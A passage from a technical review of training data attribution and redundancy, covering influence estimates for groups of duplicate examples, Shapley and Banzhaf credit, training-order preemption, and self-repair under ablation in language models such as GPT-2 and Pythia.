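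Despite these errors in size, the estimate ranked groups well. Heo and colleagues compared it with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, using groups of similar examples. Its rank correlation with the retraining results was the highest every time, exceeding that of the ordinary sum by as much as 0.67. The ordinary sum's correlation was close to zero in some of the neural networks. Adding the term from Basu and colleagues either made little difference or made the ranking much worse. The likely reason is that a neural network's parameters needn't change smoothly as the weights of its training examples change.

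The interaction term also prevented the poor choices of training data described earlier, when the ordinary scores selected many similar examples for Llama 3.1 8B. The new procedure picks one example at a time and penalizes candidates whose effects overlap with those already chosen. The resulting model averaged 66.9 over seven tasks, nearly 4 points more than with random examples. The procedure beat random selection on every task and was the best method on five. Its model scored 53% on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, but two methods that only chose text resembling the task reached 58%.

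*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of sums, which is that a total near zero may mean either that no member matters or that large effects cancel. The method splits each group into clusters and chooses a weight for each cluster's contribution, using an approximation that subtracts the removed examples' own curvature. For ten identical copies, a single weight would supply the missing factor of 11. In a classifier of dogs and fish, the estimates explained 95% of the variation with two clusters, up from 89% with one. The test compared the estimates with a local approximation of the model's response, not with retraining, and it used random groups, so it doesn't show how well the method works on real duplicates.

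Choi and colleagues also found that estimates tended to be less accurate for groups whose members had more varied scores. But variation doesn't reveal the error for duplicates, because ten identical copies have identical scores and the sum of those scores is still wrong by a factor of 11.

### Searching for the most influential subset

A researcher who doesn't know which examples belong together has to search for the group. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) study how to find the k examples whose joint removal would change a target the most. They prove that the obvious method, scoring every example and taking the top k, can fail even in linear regression and even if every individual score is exact.

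One reason is amplification, in which a group's effect exceeds the sum of its members' effects. They show that removing c identical copies has c(1 − h)/(1 − c × h) times the effect of removing one. In the ten-copy example, removing all the copies has 100 times the effect of removing one, so they can each rank low individually and still be the most influential set. The other reason is cancellation. Removing either of two examples can raise a prediction, but removing both can raise it less than removing only one of them.

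An adaptive greedy search removes the top-scoring example, refits the model, rescores the remaining examples and repeats. Hu and colleagues prove that this solves the cancellation problem for pairs in their regression setting if the most influential single example belongs to the best pair. On two tabular datasets and a small neural network for handwritten digits, the adaptive search found sets with more influence than those chosen from a single ranking, at every set size they tried.

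Amplification can still make a greedy search miss the group with the largest effect. Suppose that a prediction depends on the ten copies and also on ten unrelated examples, each of which changes it by 0.02 when removed. Removing the first copy changes the prediction by only 0.009, so a greedy search for ten examples selects the unrelated ones. Removing them changes the prediction by 0.2 in total, whereas removing the ten copies would have changed it by 0.909. If any one copy were enough for the full effect, the search would have even less information to guide it, because removing the first nine copies would change nothing.

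Checking every set is rarely possible. At a microsecond each, all the sets of ten from 100 examples would take about 200 days. In June 2026, however, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, published a fast and exact method for one important case, the slope of a fitted line. They use the fact that removing a set changes the slope by a ratio:

(sum of x × residual over the removed examples) / (sum of x² over the remaining examples)

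The residual is the gap between an example's value and the fitted line. A set can be influential because its members pull hard on the line, which makes the numerator large, or because few other examples hold the line in place, which makes the denominator small. The ten copies are influential for the second reason. Each has a residual of only 1/11, so the numerator is 10/11, but removing all ten leaves a denominator of 1, from the ridge penalty. The ratio is 0.909, which is the correct answer.

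To find the best set, the algorithm starts with a guess at the largest possible ratio. It gives each example a score of x × residual + guess × x² and selects the k examples with the highest scores. The actual ratio for that set becomes the next guess, and the algorithm stops when the set no longer changes. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the algorithm always finds the best set. Choosing 100,000 examples out of a million took less than 0.2 seconds.

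They used it to reexamine seven randomized trials of microcredit. In two of them, removing a single observation reversed the sign of the estimated effect, and removing 15 was enough in every trial. The greedy search often came close to the largest possible change but chose different observations. In the Mongolia trial, the members of the best set changed at one set size, and from that size on the greedy search fell short of the largest possible change. A greedy search can only add to the observations it has already chosen, but the best set of eleven needn't contain the best set of ten. The exact method doesn't extend to neural networks, where the effect of removing a set has no such formula.

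### The smallest set that changes a prediction

A researcher can also choose a result and look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would produce it. *Datamodels* (2022) does this for misclassification and calls the set the prediction's data support. It searches for these sets using a datamodel, a simple function, usually linear, that predicts a model's output from the list of examples in its training set. Researchers fit this function to the outputs of many models trained on random subsets of the data. Among 300 test images from CIFAR-10, a fifth had an estimated data support of fewer than 40 training images, or 0.08% of the training set.

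*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) uses influence functions to search for sets of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction. It often finds small sets, even for high-confidence predictions, so a confident prediction may have few backup examples. The paper suggests that people could use these sets to contest automated decisions. For instance, a student would have grounds to appeal a grade if removing a few examples would have raised it and those examples look mislabeled.

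When any one of k copies is enough to produce an answer, the answer's data support is k, and the supporting set is exactly those copies, a group that leave-one-out scores miss. Each copy's degree of responsibility is 1/k.

Finding the set is harder than defining it. In a linear datamodel fitted to random halves of the data, each of k copies gets a weight equal to the chance that the other k − 1 are missing, or 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. With ten copies, each weight is 1/512, and together the weights predict only about 2% of the effect of removing all ten, so a search guided by them would probably miss the copies.

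The same problem affects a common test of attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score. The test adds up a method's scores for the examples in each of several random subsets and checks how well the totals predict the outputs of models trained on those subsets. Hu and colleagues question whether a high result on this test shows that a method is good or only that it fits the assumption that effects add up. If the subsets are random halves of the training data, only one in 1,024 lacks all ten copies, so the test would almost never penalize a method for overlooking them.

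### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Shapley and Banzhaf values, which come from game theory, assign credit to single examples but take account of every possible subset of the training data. Let v(S) be the outcome of training on a set S, such as 1 if the model gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The marginal contribution of example i to a set S that lacks it is v(S with i) − v(S). The leave-one-out effect is i's marginal contribution to the set of all other examples. Shapley and Banzhaf values average i's marginal contributions over smaller sets as well.

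- **Shapley value.** Add the n examples one at a time in a random order, and average i's marginal contribution at the moment it arrives. A set of s examples gets the weight s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the chance that exactly those examples arrive before i.
- **Banzhaf value.** Average i's marginal contribution over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets of the other examples, with equal weights.

Suppose that any one of k copies is enough for the model to give the right answer and that no other data affects the answer. A copy then makes a difference only if no other copy is present. If the training examples are added in random order, each copy is the first of the k to be added with probability 1/k, so its Shapley value is 1/k. A random subset of the training data leaves out all k − 1 other copies with probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, so each copy's Banzhaf value is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹.

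| Number of copies | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each | Banzhaf, each | Banzhaf, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.063 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.020 |

Shapley values always add up to the whole effect. Banzhaf values don't, and with ten copies almost all the credit disappears.

The scores differ less when each copy helps a little. In the ridge example, each of the ten copies has a leave-one-out effect of 0.009, a Banzhaf value of 0.036 and a Shapley value of 0.091. The Shapley value equals the score each copy received earlier when the influence calculation left out the distance between the fit and the data.

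Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied the Shapley value to training data in 2019 as Data Shapley. Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia proposed Data Banzhaf in 2023, mainly because random variation between training runs disturbs its rankings less. Calculating either exactly requires the outcome for every subset of the training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the number of training runs needed for exact Shapley values grows with 2ⁿ, where n is the number of training examples, so researchers estimate the values from a sample. When there are many copies of an example, sampling works better for Shapley values than for Banzhaf values, because every random order contains a first copy, whereas a random subset rarely excludes the other nine copies in a group of ten.

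### Causation or fairness

Each of the ten documents gets a Shapley value of 1/10, even though removing one has an effect of 0 and training on one alone has an effect of 1. The value follows from four requirements for dividing credit: interchangeable examples get equal credit, an example that never changes the outcome gets none, the credit adds up to the whole effect, and the credit for a sum of two outcomes is the sum of the separate credits. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four. These requirements are sensible for payments, but causes needn't meet them. On Schaffer's view, for example, if two rocks break a window simultaneously, each is a full cause, and their causal contributions don't have to add up to one broken window.

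A good argument for dividing money equally is that a developer who can get the same fact from ten publishers has little reason to pay any of them much. But equal division ignores how the documents came about. If one newspaper established the fact and nine others copied it, all ten get the same share, since any of them would have taught the model equally well. By contrast, Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that methods for choosing a small training set to stand in for the whole often keep one of several equally important examples and skip the rest as redundant. This reduces the compute needed for training, but it would be an arbitrary way to decide who deserves credit.

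Redundancy among some examples also changes the credit of others. Suppose that, to answer a question, a model needs one document that teaches it the question's format and at least one of k documents that state the fact. If k = 1, each document has a Shapley value of 1/2. In general, the format document gets k/(k + 1), because it makes the difference whenever at least one fact document comes before it in a random order. With ten fact documents, it gets 10/11 and they share the remaining 1/11, even though the model still can't answer without the fact.

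### Copying data to gain credit

If contributors are paid according to their credit, they have a reason to submit copies. Suppose that publishers A and B each supply one document, and that either is enough to teach the model a fact. Each document then has a Shapley value of 1/2. If B instead submits nine copies, each of the ten documents has a value of 1/10. B's total rises to 9/10 and A's falls to 1/10, even though the extra copies teach the model nothing new.

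Banzhaf values leave the incentive in place if a buyer divides a fixed payment in proportion to them. Each document's value falls to 1/512, so B's total drops from 1/2 to 9/512. A's drops further, from 1/2 to 1/512, even though A has done nothing, and B again receives nine tenths of the payment.

Treating each publisher's whole collection as one unit solves this version of the problem. A and B then have a Shapley value of 1/2 each, however many copies B submits. But B could register as nine publishers. A buyer could delete duplicates before calculating the values, but would still miss paraphrases. Any rule that gives equal credit to interchangeable contributors depends on first deciding who counts as a separate contributor.

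### The same credit for a preempted example

Shapley and Banzhaf values both give Suzy and Billy 1/2 each, although only Suzy's rock hit the bottle. One throw is necessary and sufficient to break the bottle, so whoever comes first in the order makes the difference.

The same thing can happen in training. Suppose a model learns a fact from one article and already predicts it with near certainty when it is trained on a second article that states the same fact. The second article then produces almost no gradient, so it barely changes the model. The two articles still have equal Shapley values and equal Banzhaf values if either would have been enough to teach the fact on its own.

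More data would not help, because the calculation uses only v(S), which has the same limits as the removal table for Suzy and Billy. Data support and the search for the most influential subset share these limits, since they also depend only on what happens after a removal.

When the outcomes do differ, the preempted cause can even get more credit than the one that acted. In the earlier example, a vandal with a weak arm breaks a window, and his throw keeps a stronger vandal from throwing. If the weak vandal's throw breaks the window with probability 0.7 and the strong vandal's would break it with probability 0.9, the probability with both present is 0.7, because only the weak one throws. The weak vandal adds 0.7 if he comes first in the order and subtracts 0.2 if he comes second, so his Shapley value is 0.25. The strong vandal adds 0.9 if he comes first and nothing if he comes second, so his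 Shapley value is 0.45.

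## Training order and preempted examples

The order of training can show which of two identical examples a model learned from and which came too late to have an effect, a distinction that Shapley and Banzhaf values do not make. If both copies are in the same training step, they both contribute to the parameter update, as in overdetermination. If one copy comes first, the model may learn enough from it that the second has no further effect, which is preemption.

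### Two copies in turn

Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and trains on two identical examples, one after the other. The loss on each example is half the squared distance between the parameter and 1, so each training step moves the parameter toward 1 by the step size times the remaining distance.

| | Step size 1 | Step size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Move made by the first example | 1 | 0.5 |
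| Move made by the second example | 0 | 0.25 |
| Final parameter | 1 | 0.75 |
| Final parameter without the first | 1 | 0.5 |
| Final parameter without the second | 1 | 0.5 |
| Final parameter without either | 0 | 0 |

With a step size of 1, the first example closes the whole gap, so the second has a gradient of zero. Without the first, the second would make the same move. Both leave-one-out effects are therefore zero, even though only the first example moved the parameter. The second example is more like Billy's rock, which arrives after the bottle has shattered, than like the assassin in early preemption, who never fires. Halpern's definition correctly counts only the first example as a cause. Removing it while holding the second example's move at its actual value of 0 leaves the parameter at 0, and no witness makes the second example a cause.

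With a step size of 0.5, the first example moves the parameter twice as far as the second, but removing either one reduces the total movement by 0.25. If the first is removed, the second starts from a wider gap and moves the parameter by 0.5 instead of 0.25. With ten copies, the first still moves the parameter by 0.5 and the tenth by about 0.001. Removing any one reduces the total by only about 0.001, so preemption in training is usually a matter of degree.

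### Recording what each step did

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which tracks the loss on a test example during training. In its idealized form, a training example's score is the total fall in that loss over the steps that used the training example. If every step uses one training example, the scores add up to the total fall in the loss over training.

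In the two-copy example, the loss on a test point with value 1 starts at 0.5. With a step size of 1, the first copy gets a score of 0.5 and the second gets 0. With a step size of 0.5, the first gets 0.375 and the second gets 0.094, although removing either copy would raise the final loss by 0.094. Pruthi and colleagues cite duplicate examples as a reason to prefer their method to leave-one-out scores.

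Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the model over time, while most other methods define influence by changing the training set. Idealized TracIn therefore comes close to measuring production, in Hall's sense, along the actual run. It is less suitable for joint causes, because if the loss falls only once the model has seen both a format document and a fact document, it gives all the credit to whichever came second.

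Tracing every step of a long run is impractical, so the usual version of TracIn relies on checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. It adds up, over the checkpoints:

step size × (gradient for the training example · gradient for the test example)

This formula doesn't include when the model trained on the example, so two identical copies always get the same score, even if only one of them produced the effect. Pruthi and colleagues suggest also reading the score as an estimate of how much the example would have helped if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint. This counterfactual estimate can be large even for an example that the model never saw.

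### Replaying the run without an example

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, instead ask what would have happened if one example had been missing from the step that used it, with the starting parameters and all other data unchanged. They call the result trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence, a measure that Hara and colleagues first proposed in 2019. Ordinary influence functions can't provide it because they depend only on the finished model, so they give duplicates the same score regardless of when each appeared in training.

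The estimated change in the final parameters is a product of three factors:

step size × gradient when the model used the example × share of the change that survives later training

In the two-copy example, each later step multiplies the surviving share by 1 minus the step size. With a step size of 1, both copies score zero. The first had a full-size gradient, but the second copy would fully make up for its absence. The second scores zero because it had no gradient. With a step size of 0.5, the first copy's score is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 and the second's is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, so both are 0.25.

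Examining the factors separately would therefore show which copy preempted the other. Setting the surviving share to 1 has the same effect as holding every later update at its recorded value, as a witness does. The preempting copy then scores 1 and the preempted copy scores 0. HyDRA, a method from 2021, makes this simplification by treating the curvature of the loss as zero, which saves computation. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that accurate curvature mattered for predicting the results of retraining. A method that ignores how later examples compensate should predict those results badly, but it may be better for identifying which example produced the behavior during the original training run.

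Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, estimates the effect of removing an example without storing every training step. It divides training into a few segments, treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each, and calculates how much of an early change remains after the later segments. Most of their tests used three segments and six checkpoints. SOURCE averages over the random choice of batches, so it doesn't require the exact step at which the model used an example. It can distinguish a copy in pretraining from one in fine-tuning, but not two copies in the same segment.

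SOURCE was tested on models trained in two stages. In one experiment, a network trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 epochs on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The task was to predict how removing first-stage images would change the final model's answers on the 30-degree digits. SOURCE predicted these changes more accurately than influence functions and TRAK, which can't separate the stages.

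Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fix the data order and starting parameters. Their method, MAGIC, calculates the exact derivative of a model's output with respect to each example's weight, through the entire training run. To test it, they removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with MAGIC's predictions. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for existing methods, and 0.97 for Google's Gemma-2B language model, where existing methods did no better than guessing.

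Even an exact derivative can miss redundancy. If the two copies have weights w₁ and w₂ and the step size is 1, the final parameter is:

w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂

When both weights are 1, a small change in either one has no effect. MAGIC would therefore predict that removing both copies changes nothing, but the parameter would fall from 1 to 0. Tests with random removals rarely cover this case, because a random 1% of the data includes both members of a given pair only once in 10,000 times. Swapping w₁ and w₂ doesn't change the formula, just as swapping Suzy and Billy doesn't change their removal table, so fixing the order of training doesn't by itself show which copy acted.

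The table compares the methods on the two copies, with a step size of 1 and the test loss as the outcome.

| Method | First copy | Second copy | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, every step | 0.5 | 0 | What happened at the steps that used the example |
| TracIn, checkpoints | same as second | same as first | What the example would do at each checkpoint |
| Trajectory-specific leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | The actual run without the example |
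| MAGIC | 0 | 0 | The actual run with the example's weight slightly changed |
| SOURCE, one segment | same as second | same as first | An average over runs without the example |

### Influence at different stages of training

Wang and colleagues used their estimates to study Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, as it trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. The earliest training batches had a large influence on the final model. Influence then dropped, stayed low for a long period, and rose gradually toward the end.

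Wang and colleagues explain the low scores in the middle partly by later data that could teach the same things, as the second copy could in the example above. The model may therefore still have learned a lot from the middle batches. They distinguish this from forgetting, because an example's influence falls most when later examples resemble it. They also tried choosing training batches whose gradients matched those of a validation set. Doing this only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing it throughout, and cut the computation more than fivefold. Better batches in the middle seem to have made little difference to the final model, whatever the middle batches contributed at the time.

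Timing also affects self-influence, the usual measure of memorization. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three epochs and examined a passage about a military video game. After the first epoch, a similar passage about the history of war influenced the model's loss on the game passage more than the game passage itself did. After the second and third epochs, the game passage had the most influence.

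Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, show that an example can change from helpful to harmful during training. They trained a small network to list the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. The dog example helped the network learn about sparrows in the first stage and hindered it in the second.

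To check that timing mattered, Lee and colleagues removed the dog for just 100 of the 10,000 epochs and varied when the removal began. Removing it around epoch 3,000 did the most damage to learning about cats, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. They measured the loss only during those 100 epochs, so the experiment shows when the dog affected learning, but not whether the effect lasted. They warn that methods like TracIn and SOURCE, which add up influence over training, may let helpful and harmful effects cancel. Even an accurate total could hide an example that was decisive at one stage.

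They also trained a language model with 14 million parameters and studied its induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the first time. Giving repeated patterns more weight sped up the formation of these heads much more when the heads were starting to form than it did earlier. An early example may therefore have little effect because the model can't yet learn from it, and the model may learn mostly from a later copy.

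### One run or an average over runs

If a training program shuffles its data at random, it may seem wrong for credit to depend on which copy came first. Wei and colleagues treat the order as a nuisance and average over it. Pruthi and colleagues call the checkpoint version of TracIn an improvement in one sense, because it ignores an order that would differ in another run.

Influence scores can be very sensitive to training order. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, and the only change between runs was to swap the first two images of the digit 1. One of those images got a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. They regard this as a sign that existing scores are unreliable. But preemption would produce the same pattern, because the network learns most from the first 1 it sees. They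 didn't test that explanation.

Averaging over training orders makes sense for decisions about future models. A developer choosing data for the next training run doesn't yet know what order the examples will come in, and a publisher's payment shouldn't depend on how the data was shuffled. In the two-copy example, averaging the idealized TracIn scores over both orders gives each copy half the credit, which is its Shapley value.

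But half the credit could mean that a copy has half the effect in every run, or the full effect in half the runs. In a similar example from Panda and colleagues, removing one data point always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% but only one time in ten. The averages are equal, but a developer who retrains once will probably see a benefit only from removing the first. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* compares the full distribution of outcomes instead of the average, and can find examples that change the distribution without changing its average.

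Ilyas and Engstrom object to averaging because people often want to know about one particular model, which had only one training order. Suzy's rock may have arrived before Billy's by luck, but it still broke the bottle. Someone investigating why a released model repeats a false claim can reasonably ask which documents taught it the claim, even if another shuffle would have given a different answer. Standard Shapley values can't answer this question because they are the same for every model that a training procedure might produce from the same data. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the credit at each step of the actual run. In the two-copy example, this gives all the credit to the first copy.

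Results for single runs are also more flexible. Ilyas and Engstrom note that researchers can average them over many random seeds to get the usual average effect, but can't recover a single run's result from that average. For each seed, the retraining test in *LoRIF* uses the same starting parameters and data order for the runs with and without an example, then averages the results across seeds.

Developers choose much of the training order deliberately, for instance by putting general text before specialized text. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) separates what data contributed in the past from what more of it would add now, because data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it. An investigator tracing the ability's origin needs to know the past contribution, while a developer deciding what to train on next needs to know what more of the data would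 add.

Earlier examples sometimes also determine which later ones exist. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) studies systems whose behavior affects the data they learn from next, and points out that methods based on a single run usually keep the later data fixed. Suppose a robot stops practicing a task after its first success. That success preempts a second one, which is therefore never recorded. Replaying the training data without the first success would make that success look indispensable, although the robot would have kept practicing and probably succeeded again.

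## Ablation and self-repair in language models

Researchers know much more about redundancy among components than among training documents, because experiments on components need no retraining. In the best-studied example, GPT-2 small can still do a simple task after researchers remove the attention heads that normally produce the answer.

### The indirect object task and its backup heads

In indirect object identification (IOI), a model has to finish a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, scored GPT-2 small by subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". This margin averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

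They traced the behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The main route through the circuit has three steps:

1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

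The circuit also includes two negative name movers, which attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the prediction, which would limit the loss when it is wrong.

Each class contains several similar heads, so the researchers ablated all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%. They then measured again which heads raised the logit for "Mary" and found new ones, the eight strongest of which they called backup name movers. Even before the ablation, four of these backups behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly followed "John".

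Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same pattern in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers reduced a margin of 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Their method uses this gap between the combined effect and the sum to search for backups.

### Direct and total effects

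A component's total effect is the change in the model's output when researchers replace the component's output and let everything after it recompute. Its direct effect is the change when they make the same replacement but hold every other component at its value from the normal run. Measuring the total effect applies the ordinary but-for test, and measuring the direct effect applies a but-for test with a witness, in Halpern's sense, that includes all the other components.

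McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) show in *The Hydra Effect* that direct effects are easy to calculate. The model computes its logits from the sum of its components' outputs, so if the final normalization is held fixed, each component's direct contribution to a token's logit depends only on its own output.

The difference between the two effects measures self-repair:

self-repair = direct contribution lost − fall in the logit

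*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which an attention head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Changes elsewhere in the model make up the other 0.3.

The direct effect also misses some influences, since it counts only what a component writes straight to the output. It leaves out the influence of heads that work through other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

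### Whole layers and single heads

McGrath and colleagues compared the two measures in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. To ablate a layer's attention, they replaced its output on a prompt with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that rely on it. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. For layers in the middle of the network, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship between a layer's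 direct effect and the later compensation was tightest at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

Wang and colleagues had guessed that models repair themselves because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that can work without them. But DeepMind trained this model without dropout and it still repairs itself, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor the same robustness.

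Removing a whole layer is a large intervention, and both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its ordinary training text, and made similar measurements in other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, later changes might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the ablation had removed on another. Their comparison across models averages over only the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect.

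### Rescaling, suppression and backups

Self-repair has at least three mechanisms, and only one of them involves a backup cause.

**Rescaling.** Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the logit, where r is the old divisor over the new one:

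change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit − r × direct contribution lost

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and r is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. A 2% rescaling therefore offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component's output has changed. In their measurements, rescaling restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, which they regard as only a rough guide. Zeroing a head's output can even raise the correct logit. They found this for a head in a final layer, where only the rescaling could have caused the increase.

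Some components lower the logit of whatever the model is about to predict. If a head adds 1 to a logit and thereby triggers a later component that subtracts 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the suppression stops too. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, showed that one of the negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10, works like this on all kinds of text. When they ablated the name movers, the two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later components. Rushing and Nanda found individual neurons with the same role. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP often offset a tenth of the effect of ablating one head, but in a smaller model they examined, the neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt.

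Some components contribute little until another is missing. McDougall and colleagues examined the parameters that connect the IOI heads and found that the output of the name movers makes the backup heads attend less to names. This closely resembles early preemption, in which one assassin holds fire on seeing the other shoot. An experiment by Rushing and Nanda supports the comparison. When they gave the backup heads the same residual stream that the name movers receive, which doesn't yet include the name movers' output, the backups began copying names. They suggest that many heads respond to a signal that a task is still undone, and that the earliest of these heads does the task and removes the signal. They also list evidence against this as a general account, since some common types of head don't seem to have backups.

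A simplified model from McGrath and colleagues shows why suppression should be distinguished from backup. Suppose a component normally outputs 3, and a later component's output is added to it. If the later component always outputs the negative of the first, the total is 0 with or without the first component. If the later component instead outputs 0 normally and 3 when the first is missing, the total is always 3. The first component's total effect is zero in both cases, but a backup preserves the answer only in the second.

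When removing a head also stops suppression, ablation correctly measures the head's but-for effect, and there is no hidden cause. The head raised the logit by 1 but also triggered suppression that lowered it by 0.7, so its net contribution was 0.3. Ablation hides a second source of the answer only when a backup takes over, so studies that report a single figure for self-repair overstate the amount of preemption.

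### Holding the backups still

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the three mechanisms separately. They ablated retrieval heads, which include heads like the name movers, on IOI sentences. When they removed ten of these heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the model compensated for 0.97 logits of the resulting loss. The suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 of this and rescaling for about 0.14. The other 0.51 was the net change in all the remaining heads and MLPs.

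They also ran the test that Halpern's definition calls for, ablating the retrieval heads while fixing the outputs of the compensating heads at their values from the normal run. They chose the heads to fix using a separate set of prompts, selecting those responsible for 90% of the positive response. The table gives the results in logits for four of the six Pythia models they tested. A negative number means that the margin grew.

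| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with backups held | Fall with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the two smallest models, ordinary ablation suggests that the retrieval heads were useless or even slightly harmful. Ablating them while holding the other heads fixed shows a contribution close to the one calculated directly. Most of the difference between the two ablation results comes from the suppressors, so these models are weaker examples of preemption than their total self-repair suggests. In the 12B model, holding the backups fixed increases the damage from ablation by 0.30, which is good evidence that the backups had compensated for the missing heads.

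Larger models compensated less for the ablation. The output fell by about two thirds of the removed contribution in the 12B model, but not at all in the 410M model. The 12B model still had backups, spread over 34 heads, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that other heads may have partly canceled their effect. If this trend continued, ablation would become more reliable as models grow, but the evidence comes from one task and from models that are small by current standards, and the Chinchilla model compensated far more on factual prompts.

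Ablation can put a network into states that never occur on real text, and Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of this. But compensation also follows milder damage. When Gupta and colleagues stored the parameters of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, the heads kept working but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, while the margin fell by only 0.54.

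### Whether the backups are dormant

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair doesn't switch on a dormant backup at all. Instead of deleting a signal, they weakened it by degrees, moving a component's activation from its normal value toward its value on a prompt with the opposite answer. They mainly studied true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. As the signal from those neurons changed, most of the later units they examined responded roughly in a straight line:

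contribution = fixed part + slope × signal

The signal is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the distinction between true and false is gone, and −1 when it is reversed. Of 81 later units, 52 had a clearly negative slope, so they supported the verdict more as the signal weakened. Support from a unit that switched on only when the signal was lost would instead stay flat and then rise.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on IOI by weakening two of the name movers. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit, including five backup name movers, followed a line with a negative slope. The suppressing head in layer 10 had by far the steepest slope. They conclude that the reported backup is a reduction in opposition that was already present.

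This is convincing for heads that lower the answer's logit in the normal run, but less convincing for the backups. A backup with a fixed part of 0.13 and a slope of −0.13 would contribute nothing in the normal run and 0.13 once the signal was gone. Its response would be a straight line, but the working heads would still keep it from contributing in the normal run. The evidence is compatible with preemption by degrees, like that between two copies of a document in training. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests show the response is smooth, but don't favor a straight line over other smooth curves.

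### Which causes a single ablation misses

Mueller argued in 2024 that interpretability research systematically misses redundant causes, and gave backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples of preemption. On this account, ablating components one at a time finds the working cause but misses the backup, whose effect appears only after the working cause is removed.

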